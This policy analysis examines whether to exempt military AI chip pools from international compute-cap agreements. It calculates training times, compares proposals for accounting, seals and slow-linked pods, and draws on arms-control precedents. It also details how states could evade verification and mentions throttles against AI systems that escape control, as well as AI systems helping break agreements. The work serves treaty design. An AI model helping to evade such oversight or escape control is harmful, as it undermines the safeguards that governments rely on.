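| 10^24 FLOP | about 79 H100s | about 16 H100s |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 79,000 H100s | about 16,000 H100s |

These figures use the speed assumed earlier, and faster chips or better-engineered runs would shrink the pools. The exemption would be too small for almost any agency at the lower cap, but it might be large enough for useful work at the higher one, where a one-tonne rule for chips begins to look possible.

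Chips can also switch tasks in minutes. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of unused weapons-grade uranium within about a month, because turning it into bomb parts takes time. Using submarine fuel for a bomb would take longer, since somebody would have to cut open the reactor, which would leave traces. Ten thousand H100s could stop translating phone calls, train a model past 10^24 FLOP in three days and go back to translating. A rule that monitoring resumes "as soon as" a chip returns to civilian work would be nearly useless if the violation had already happened. Limits built into the chips or the cluster would have to prevent the switch.

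The chemical cap works largely because one tonne covers a country's whole protective programme, while a war takes thousands of tonnes. But an intelligence agency may need tens of thousands of chips just to run models for its analysts. A tenth of Amazon's planned government capacity could hold 130,000 H100s, and an exempt pool of that size would exceed even the 10^27 cap in a little over seven months.

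## How an exemption can become a loophole

An exempt pool is too large if its chips, running continuously, could complete a forbidden training run before anyone noticed. The largest safe pool therefore depends on the cap on training compute. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

### What $9 billion would buy

The $9 billion the White House sought for the spy agencies' chips gives a rough idea of how large an American pool might become. If half went on chips and the rest on buildings, power and cooling, the $4.5 billion for chips would buy about 144,000 H100s at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each.

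| Training cap | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 144,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 200 days |

The share spent on chips is a guess. If it were a quarter, the agencies could buy about 72,000 chips, which would still pass 10^24 FLOP within ten hours. The price is uncertain too. The agencies want newer chips, which do more computing for the money, but equipping secure buildings costs more than equipping ordinary ones. Power could also limit them, since 144,000 H100s would draw about 144 megawatts, more than twice the reported maximum draw of the NSA's Utah data centre. The table's figures also rest on the assumption that several agencies with separate networks could use all their chips for one job.

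But the assumed speed may be too low. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed in 8-bit numbers, which is about 2.5 times the speed assumed here. At that speed, 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day, and 144,000 would reach 10^27 in about 80 days.

Some proposals would limit speed as well as totals. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals lists two that would forbid any cluster faster than 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. At peak speed, those limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so a single cluster of 144,000 would exceed both.

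A pool's share of the world's chips has no effect on how fast it can train a model. A defence ministry might still defend a pool of 144,000 chips by pointing out that it would be less than 0.1% of the 200 million H100-equivalents that *AI 2040* expects by the start of 2029. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on the absolute number that nobody monitors, and the same reasoning applies here.

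Fine-tuning could reach a compute limit even sooner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model built before the agreement. Ten thousand H100s would reach that limit in about seven hours. Intelligence agencies are more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train a new one, so this limit matters more to them than the cap on new training.

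### Why the safe size shrinks

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A fixed cap therefore lets through better models every year. To go on limiting the same level of ability, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds a year and shrink the exempt pool to match:

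| Years since the agreement began | Cap that limits the same level of ability | Largest pool that needs at least a year to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 8,800 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 H100s |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 330 H100s |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another discovery of that size would lower the safe size of a pool from 79,000 to about 11,000.

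Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, are less worried about this trend. They point out that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers should stay ahead and could use their stronger models for defence. Governing the leading models of the day would then be enough. That argument works if the leaders keep advancing, but under a cap, everyone who obeys it stops at the same level of computation, and a state with a large pool of exempt chips could pass them.

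The table assumes that research continues at its recent pace. An agreement could slow it by restricting research too, but a small exempt pool would be enough for much of the forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Researchers also need bigger tests, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, but an exempt pool of 10,000 chips would have room for both the small experiments and the bigger tests.

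Agencies are likely to want more chips each year, while the number that is safe to exempt falls. Negotiators who agreed to a quota of 79,000 chips would have to persuade two defence ministries to give up two thirds of it within a year.

### How exemptions fail

An exemption gives companies a reason to call their work secret. Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. If the draft had a defence exemption, a company with a military contract could avoid all these steps by doing the same work for its military customer. The label might be partly true, for example if a model planned deliveries for both an army and a supermarket. The government that benefits from the model would also decide whether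 the label was fair.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might also let some chips "go missing" and use them in a secret data centre while claiming ordinary losses. That claim is believable only if some chips really do get lost. If a state with 144,000 exempt chips wrote off 1% of them a year and nobody checked, after five years it would have about 7,200 written-off chips, enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in four days.

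A model is easier to move out of the exempt pool than a chip, because its finished weights are a file that someone can copy to an ordinary data centre. The chips there only have to run the model, which does not count as training. As a partial check, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every publicly available model to match a training run that verifiers have already confirmed. Verifiers would know from a model without a match that somebody had broken the rule. This would stop a company from openly selling a model trained in the exempt pool, but not an army from using one in private, which is what a rival would fear most. Scher lists the stricter measure of restricting monitored chips to approved models.

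Secret sites can provide cover for undeclared ones. If a satellite photographs an unexplained building with a large array of cooling towers, the rival will ask what is inside. Without an exemption, the host has to declare the site or let someone look inside, but with one it can answer that the building is classified, whether or not it holds exempt chips. The parties could prevent this by listing the exempt sites at the start and treating any other large computing site as a violation. Listing sites would be hard for an agency that wanted to keep a site's existence secret.

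Finally, each rival government may ask for a larger pool in response to the other's. Each would know that the other had unmonitored chips but not how they were being used, so it would plan for the worst. Aarne and Petrie fear that if only some data centres prove what they are computing, governments could continue an AI race in the others. An open-ended exemption would encourage this, because governments could enlarge their pools without breaking any rule.

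### Keeping accounts of exempt chips

Most of these failures are easier to prevent if the parties count the exempt chips at the start and record every chip that later enters or leaves the exemption. No proposal sets out such a system for exempt chips, but its parts appear in rules for other chips.

The parties would begin with a fixed quota for each state. They would have to measure it in computing capacity rather than number of chips, because chips keep improving. If an agency replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 chips that were each 2.5 times as fast, its capacity would grow to 25,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty measures a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since memory also affects what a cluster can train.

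The quota would also have to cover all of a state's exempt sites together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, considers leaving small data centres unmonitored because they have too few chips for a large training run. But better methods of training across several sites may let a state combine many small data centres for one run.

Next, each state would list its exempt chips by serial number. Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and how they are connected. States would update the register at least every 90 days. An agency could file the same details for its exempt chips without describing what they are used for.

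Inspectors would then put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets that hold the chips. A seal shows only whether someone has opened the cabinet since the last visit, so it gives away very little. The IAEA already relies on more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, along with about 1,400 cameras. Cameras would be harder for a spy agency to accept, because they might record staff or screens.

After that, the state would report every chip that entered or left the pool. The draft treaty would require the state to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval before moving the chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. In an emergency, the state could move chips first and report the transfer afterwards. Verifiers would also follow new chips from the factory until technicians installed them, so every chip that arrived at an exempt site would already have a record.

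The last rule would allow replacements only in exchange for returned chips. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A state that claimed to have lost 1,000 chips would have 1,000 fewer in its pool, so a false claim would gain it nothing. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility. An agency might refuse to let equipment that had held secrets leave the building, and inspectors would then have to watch its destruction on site.

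Spot checks would make the accounts credible without a full count. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips and 500 of them are gone. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If only 100 are gone, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to get back to 95%. Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to factories and calculate that testing one chip in every thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

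Aarne and Petrie would also have chips record when they were switched on and off, so that an owner would have to explain any gap in the record. This might help show that nobody had secretly modified a chip. But on a classified site, anyone reading the log could also tell when the agency was busy, so a defence ministry would probably resist a log more than it would resist a seal.

Good accounting of exempt chips would limit how much civilian work a state could relabel as exempt and how many chips it could divert. It would not show whether the remaining chips were training a forbidden model, or stop someone from carrying a finished model out on a disk. Accounting works best when the exempt pool is too small for a violation, as with the one-tonne limit on nerve agents.

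### Sites that nobody declared

Accounts cover only the chips that a state declares. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that a state trying hard to conceal a site could hide up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. Half of the $9 billion might buy 144,000 chips, so an uncapped exemption could openly allow more computing than a state could easily hide. A state with both the hidden site and the exempt chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

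Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the limit on computing falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. Declared chips are no harder to watch under a lower limit, but hidden sites can be smaller, and smaller sites resemble more of the buildings around them. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts.

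If verifiers reliably tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly at the start, because those sites could not receive more chips afterwards. Exempting agencies from the opening declaration would therefore cause most of its harm early. Chips missing from the first count might never appear in a later one.

The estimate of what a state could hide is rough. The figure of 10,000 for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding rests on one analysis of public satellite images. The paper behind the estimate notes that researchers have studied active concealment very little, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aarne and Petrie are more cautious about governments, which could pressure companies to falsify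 their records. They doubt that anyone could prove that no secret state data centre exists, but they expect that verifiers could reduce the unaccounted-for computing to about the level available from gaming chips.

Informants may reveal violations that satellites miss. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offering asylum to them and their families. The commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These incentives would have less effect inside an exempt site, because its staff would be used to keeping secrets and most of them would have no way of knowing whether a training run was above the cap.

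### How growth uses up the warning time

An agreement also weakens if the parties keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing capacity continues to double every six months. If the follower secretly restarts its programme on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The later the follower restarts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though neither country has trained a better model before the restart.

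With less time to respond, the leader needs closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

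Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The model also includes no exempt pools. If an exempt pool of 10,000 H100s doubled every six months, it would reach 160,000 after two years and could then complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about six months, compared with eight years at its original size. A fixed quota would prevent this without extra monitoring of what the chips were doing.

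### The case for an unmonitored reserve

Defence officials can argue that without an exemption there would be no agreement. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, no level of inspection at the intelligence compound satisfied both sides. If the parties left the compound out, they could still monitor the commercial sites, which have most of the chips.

A reserve might also make an agreement safer to join. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* argues that people underrate the risk of the deal collapsing, and that this risk is bigger than that of a covert project. A government that could lose access to its monitored chips in a crisis would want some that no rival could touch. Having chips ready to use could also help it respond to cheating quickly. In Gan's main example, if the leader takes two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the agreement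 remains worthwhile for only about 11 months instead of 19.

Exempt chips would also help a state that wanted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie estimate when a state would do better to keep an agreement than to break it and race. In a simplified version, a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5 and losing it at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. The state will keep the agreement only if it thinks the race carries at least an 11% risk of catastrophe. If a large exempt pool raised its chance of winning to 90%, it would have to put that risk at 26% or more. Exempt pools could therefore tempt a state to cheat unless its leaders were very afraid of a race.

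In their draft, Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks, rather than an exemption, at sites that are sensitive for national security. These sites would have more automated monitoring, less access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. The researchers recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and they worry that other countries would see the special treatment as unfair.

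The case for a reserve is strongest if the cap is high and the quota is small. Under a 10^27 cap, a pool that would need five years to exceed the cap could still run models for many analysts, although better training methods would gradually make it less safe. Under a 10^24 cap, a pool that would take equally long to exceed the cap would be too small for an intelligence agency. To combine a cap that low with a useful reserve, negotiators would have to limit what the exempt chips could do.

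## Limiting what exempted chips can do

Ten thousand exempt chips could be used to exceed a low training cap only if they could all work on the same model. If a physical restriction prevented that, the agency that owned them could keep its work secret, and the verifier would only have to check that the restriction was still in place. Researchers have proposed several of these capability limits, which apply regardless of what software the chips run. Most work because training a large model takes far more communication between chips than running one.

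### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually split a large training run among many groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of every step, which lasts a few seconds, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated for each weight and average them to keep the copies identical. The data they exchange is about as large as the model. A group that only runs the model receives questions and sends back answers, which are tiny by comparison.

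In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate how much data chips would need to communicate when training and when running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. During training, a group of 128 H100s would have to send the other groups about 131 gigabytes a second. When running the model, the same group would need about 85 kilobytes a second to receive text as fast as it could process it, roughly 1.5 million times less.

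A pod is a fixed group of chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. Suppose several pods train a model with 200 billion weights together. Stored as 16-bit numbers, each pod's updates come to 400 GB, or 3,200 gigabits, which take 320 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute and the pods exchange updates after every step, the run takes 33 times as long as it would without the wait.

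If the pods can train independently for 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait 320 seconds, which lengthens the run by only about 6%. Slow links therefore prevent large training runs only if training independently for long periods significantly degrades the model.

### Sealed pods

If slow links do prevent pods from working together on one run, the size of a single pod determines how quickly its owner can complete a forbidden run. At the speed assumed earlier, a sealed pod of 64 H100s performs about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 452 days, or about 15 months, to reach 10^24 FLOP. An agency with 2,000 such pods would still need 15 months.

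That estimate depends on the assumed speed. At the higher speed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 64 chips would reach the cap in six months, and about 30 chips would take a year. Even at the lower speed, a 64-chip pod would exceed the draft's separate limit on fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP, in 45 days.

In 2024 a RAND working paper proposed building the restriction into chips, so that each could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. No current chip has this feature, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that manufacturers could not add it to many of the chips already in use.

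Scher and Thiergart would instead put the restriction in the network equipment, so that it works with existing chips. A physical switch would let each pod communicate at either about 1 megabit per second or the usual 400 gigabits per second. A metal enclosure around the pod could block hidden radio transmitters. Inspectors would check the cables, switch and enclosure without needing to see the code, weights or data. Cameras would watch the equipment between random visits. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years.

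A 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B, so one proposal is to open a fast link briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. An agency could also use that time to exchange training updates. The parties could reduce this risk by letting the fast link carry data only inward, because a pod in a shared training run has to send its updates out. Classified networks already use devices that pass data in only one direction.

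Pods might suit armed forces better than a rule based on location. Harack and colleagues expect militaries to tolerate only very rough checks on where their AI chips are, so a regime would need another way to limit the size of military training runs. But they warn that an owner could easily reconfigure a pod built from ordinary network equipment, and that only comprehensive monitoring would catch this.

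### Other ways to limit a chip

Chips could encrypt the traffic between them and accept messages only from chips that hold the right keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to cap the number of chips that can work together. Encryption would also protect the agency's data from anyone tapping the cables. The keys would have to survive an attack by the chips' owner, here a state with its own laboratories.

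The parties could also keep fast network equipment out of exempt sites, which would require no change to the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends that controls on chips also consider the equipment that links chips inside a server and the speed of the chips' memory. A rule that applies only above a certain link speed can miss clusters with slower links. A 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters above a set size only if their links exceeded 100 gigabits per second, so it would not have covered the pods in the example, which have 10-gigabit links.

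A cap on memory would restrict training models more than running them. Training has to store a model's weights along with their updates and other intermediate values, which takes about 14 bytes per weight in Rahman's calculations. Running the model takes one or two bytes per weight, plus some working space. A pod with 1,280 GB of fast memory, as much as 16 H100s have, could train a model with about 91 billion weights but run one with roughly 600 billion. Rahman proposes requiring owners to register clusters that reach 1,280 GB, because existing proposals are based only on speed and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

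Limits on total computation suit an intelligence agency less well. Al Ramiah and colleagues include tamper-proof caps on FLOP among their tools for halting dangerous training. A chip that translates phone calls all year would use up its allowance as quickly as one that trains a model, unless it could distinguish translation from training. On-chip counting also still needs research, according to Ansari (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips have it.

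Another possibility is to slow the chips. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted the small, fast memory on the chip. Cutting one of the memory resources to an eighth of its normal level slowed some of the calculations involved in running a language model by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond. They designed the throttle as a brake on AI systems that escape control, and they tested it on running models, not training them. If it slowed training by 80%, 320 throttled chips would train no faster than 64 normal ones, but the agency's translations would slow down too. The design also assumes that nobody can alter the circuits, which is doubtful when a state owns the chips. An army would fear a throttle controlled by a rival as much as an off switch.

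No proposal sets an inspection timetable for classified sites. The frequencies below are estimates, based on how easily an owner could reverse each limit:

| Limit | What a verifier checks | How often | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pods with slow outside links | Cables, switches and enclosures | Constantly, by seal or camera, with random visits | Fit faster cables |
| Encrypted links to a fixed group of chips | Which keys each chip holds | At installation and after repairs | Extract the keys or alter the chip |
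| No fast network equipment | Deliveries and the contents of racks | At each delivery, with random visits | Bring in equipment bought secretly |
| Less memory per pod | The type and number of chips | At installation, then through seals | Swap in chips with more memory |
| Throttled chips | A sample of chips in a laboratory | At the factory, then occasionally | Alter the chip or forge the signal that lifts the throttle |

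If a limit depends on how the chips are cabled together, the time between inspections should be shorter than the time an owner would need to rewire the pods and finish a forbidden run. Ten thousand reconnected H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, so inspectors visiting monthly would find the broken seals only after the violation. Under a 10^27 FLOP cap, yearly visits would be enough.

### Training over slow links

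Researchers have spent several years reducing how much pods need to communicate. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training when pods exchanged changes every 500 steps, but on a model with only 150 million weights. When other researchers tried it with 1.1 billion weights, the results were slightly worse than ordinary training with exchanges every 125 steps, and worse still with exchanges every 500. The 6% delay in the example above is therefore optimistic.

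Google has since tested a related method on larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) describes training divided among eight groups of chips, each of which sent a twenty-fourth of the model at every step. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion weights, scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, and training them took roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups could use different types of chip, and the run continued when some of them dropped out. Google wants these features because hardware often fails in very large clusters, but they would also help a state combining scattered pods.

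In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Participants sent only the largest changes, compactly encoded, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller.

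The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. The comparison is only rough, because the finished model did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests and the two were trained on different data. According to Rahman, the training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half of the draft treaty's cap.

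The same compression would reduce the 400 GB in the earlier example to about 5.5 GB, which a 10-gigabit link could send in about four seconds. That would barely delay pods that exchange updates every 30 steps, so a 10-gigabit limit now looks far too high.

The methods are still improving. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that when bandwidth is scarce, sending fewer numbers to more partners produces better models than the reverse.

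Rahman estimated that small sites, each under the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could together exceed the treaty's training cap within two years using ordinary internet connections. The estimate is a large extrapolation, because Rahman fitted its main assumptions to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to hundreds of sites. The copies diverge more as sites are added, so each extra site contributes less, but how much less is uncertain at that scale.

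### How slow is slow enough

No study has yet established a link speed that would make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart offer 1 Mb/s only as an illustration, and Harack and colleagues take their figure from the same calculation. Scher and Thiergart started with the 131 GB a second that conventional training needs. They guessed that better methods could make each exchange of data a hundred times smaller and exchanges a hundred times less frequent, which leaves 13 MB a second, or about 100 Mb/s. They then set the limit about a hundred times lower.

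They call this adjustment rough. The estimate uses a 10,000-fold reduction in communication, while Lidin and colleagues' methods achieved a reduction of a few thousand times, so the estimate still has some margin. Al Ramiah and colleagues think measures such as link speed are too complex and variable to trigger a pause in AI development, and prefer to count FLOP.

Rahman's model suggests that a very strict bandwidth limit would be costly to evade. The hardware needed to reach 10^25 FLOP from many small sites costs about $13 million with 1 Gb/s links, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. But the published figures don't cover slower links, and they are for someone who has to buy the chips, which an intelligence agency would already own.

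At 1 Mb/s, a pod in the earlier example would need about 12 hours to send its 5.5 GB of compressed updates. The run would take nearly 150 times as long as one with fast links if pods could work alone for only 30 steps between exchanges, and about ten times as long if they could work alone for 500. Nobody has shown 500 steps with such heavy compression at this scale, but a limit meant to last for years would have to account for the possibility.

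Scher and Thiergart aim to make training about a hundred times slower, which would be a strong limit only if the cap is high. With the pool of 144,000 H100s in the earlier example, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 20 days instead of five hours, and reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 55 years instead of 200 days. The real delays would be longer, because splitting the work among more than 2,000 pods would waste computation.

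### The A800 and H800

The United States has already tried limiting chips by the speed of their links. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with links of 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800, which was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB a second, and the H800, which was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Their processing speed for AI work was unchanged.

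DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged roughly 80% of the speed assumed here for an unrestricted H100. DeepSeek did much of the work in less precise 8-bit numbers, which makes the H800 look better in this comparison.

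In October 2023 the United States stopped judging chips by link speed and began judging them mainly by their processing power and processing power per unit of area. This brought the A800 and H800 under the export ban.

The episode shows that a mild limit does little, but it is weaker evidence about a severe one. A link of 400 GB a second is 320 times as fast as a 10-gigabit link and about 3 million times as fast as 1 Mb/s. The American rule also limited only the links between neighbouring chips, not the network between servers. Even so, Nvidia designed its chips to fall just under the limit, and DeepSeek's engineers adapted their software to the hardware they could get. A defence ministry's engineers could respond to a new threshold in the same ways.

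The limit on the H800's link speed seems to have lasted. There is no public evidence that anyone restored the links to full speed, which suggests that a limit built in at the factory is harder to remove than one that depends on cables.

### Weapons altered to show a limit

Arms control has long dealt with machines that look alike but do different jobs. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty signed in 1979, limited heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft with the same airframe as one of its bombers. The treaty required the tankers to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed they could not do a bomber's job. The United States could then check the aircraft by satellite, without visiting an airbase.

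Under SALT II, the difference between aircraft had to affect what they could do, so a painted mark was not enough. The United States also used simple labels, such as the curved fairings it added to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could recognise them. A seal on a pod is a similar label, while a missing network connector would be a functional difference. SALT II never came into force, though both governments said they would respect its limits, so its rules are weak evidence of how such differences hold up in a dispute.

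New START provides better evidence. To meet the treaty's limits by February 2018, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines and altered 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. Those 97 launchers and bombers equalled about an eighth of the 800 the treaty allowed each side. Russia complained that the changes were reversible and that it could not confirm the tubes and aircraft were unable to use nuclear weapons. American officials replied that the conversions met the treaty's terms. Russian inspectors had the right to examine converted weapons, but the dispute was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

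Pods would probably cause a worse dispute than missile tubes. Restoring a missile tube takes specialised work on a submarine, which a rival has some chance of noticing. Technicians could reconnect pods with ordinary cables inside a closed building, out of satellites' view. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could remove the chips' external connectors or order chips made without them.

Permanent changes are a disadvantage for the owner, who cannot undo them. Scher and Thiergart count reversibility as an advantage because it lets the parties relax the limits later or leave the agreement, but they acknowledge that it also makes the agreement easier to break. A defence ministry that kept exempt chips for a crisis would want to be able to reconnect them, and its rival would fear that it might. Ansari argues that treaty-verification hardware should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do,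 but need not make it impossible. This standard is more realistic against a state, but it helps only if the other side can respond before the forbidden run is finished.

### Whether a pod is useful to an army

A 64-chip pod is big enough to run today's large models. It has about 5,100 GB of fast memory, enough for a model with around two trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would fit. The leading American companies keep the sizes of their models secret, so an agency would have to ask its supplier whether a particular model would fit.

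Scher and Thiergart cite tests in which 16 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B wrote about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of one). At that rate, a 64-chip pod could write about 350 million tokens a day. If an analyst asked 100 questions a day and each answer took 1,000 tokens, one pod could serve more than 3,000 analysts. Many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If they used ten times as many tokens per answer, the pod could serve about 350 analysts.

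A 1 Mb/s link would be enough for text, since the pod would take in only about 0.34 Mb/s even when reading at full speed. Images and audio would need more bandwidth. A 1 GB satellite image would take more than two hours to arrive, and the link could carry only about 80 phone calls at once, even if they were compressed as they are on mobile networks. An agency could transcribe the calls elsewhere and send in the text. Another solution would be a fast inward link with a slow outward one, because the results of the analysis are usually small. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting different limits for traffic in and out.

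The size of the pod is harder to settle. Scher and Thiergart think models may run most efficiently on pods of around 128 chips, but 128 H100s would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Newer hardware makes this conflict worse. The Grace Blackwell chips that American spy agencies want come in racks of 72, and one rack is about as fast as 164 H100s, based on figures in Rahman's hardware list. A single rack could pass the cap in about six months without any outside links. Under a 10^27 cap, the same rack would need almost 500 years.

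If negotiators also wanted to stop armies from running the largest models, they could shrink the pods much further. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, too little to run Llama 3.1 405B efficiently. But pods that small would defeat the purpose of an exemption meant to let agencies keep using today's models.

### Gains without a large training run

Capability limits would not address the dangers of running models. An agency can search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks with a finished model, as the NSA did with Mythos on its own. It can also get more from the same model by using more computing on each answer. Rahman notes that developers can match the effect of a larger training run this way.

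Running a model can also produce training data for a better one. At the speeds in Scher and Thiergart's figures, 144,000 H100s could generate 15 trillion tokens in about 19 days, roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each 64-chip pod would send out only about 0.07 Mb/s, far below the limit. Most of the text might be worthless for training, and a large model would still have to be trained on it somewhere. Harack and colleagues say nobody knows how far this technique could go. Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating such data came to take up most of the computation in training, limits on links might not slow training much.

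DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a small final training stage can add. DeepSeek started with V3 and improved its reasoning by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. The company reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for V3. On chip-hours alone, a 64-chip pod could do the same work in a little over three months. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. At 14 bytes per weight, training a model of V3's size would take about 9,400 GB, nearly twice what 64 H100s have. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips has about 13,800 GB, which would be enough.

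A tight memory cap would therefore protect against some gains that would still be possible with slow links. It would not stop agencies from improving smaller models, and engineers are likely to find ways to train with less memory.

An exempt pool could also speed up AI research. Scher and Thiergart worry that capable AI systems could help a state break an agreement, for example by finding ways to train across slow links. The pods could do this research just by running AI systems that write and test code, without training anything, and the resulting methods could weaken the limit that made the exemption acceptable.

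## Cloud companies and AI labs with classified customers

American agencies mostly use models that AI labs such as OpenAI have trained in commercial data centres, so monitoring only those sites would still cover the largest stage of many military models' development. It would not track a model after a copy reached a classified network.

### From commercial chips to a classified network

Suppose an AI lab trains a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, two months of training uses about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^27 cap. The verifier monitors the data centre, so it can confirm how many chips the lab used and for how long.

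The lab then gives the finished model to an intelligence agency. The weights take up 2 terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers and fit on one portable disk, so the verifier is unlikely to notice the transfer. A cloud company installs the model in a classified region for the agency, which fine-tunes it on intercepted messages. Analysts use it every day until a newer version arrives.

| Stage | What the AI lab sees | What the cloud company sees | What cleared company staff see | What the agency sees | What the verifier sees |
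|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on commercial chips | Everything | Chips, power and timing, if it owns the site | The same as their colleagues | What the lab shares | The size of the run |
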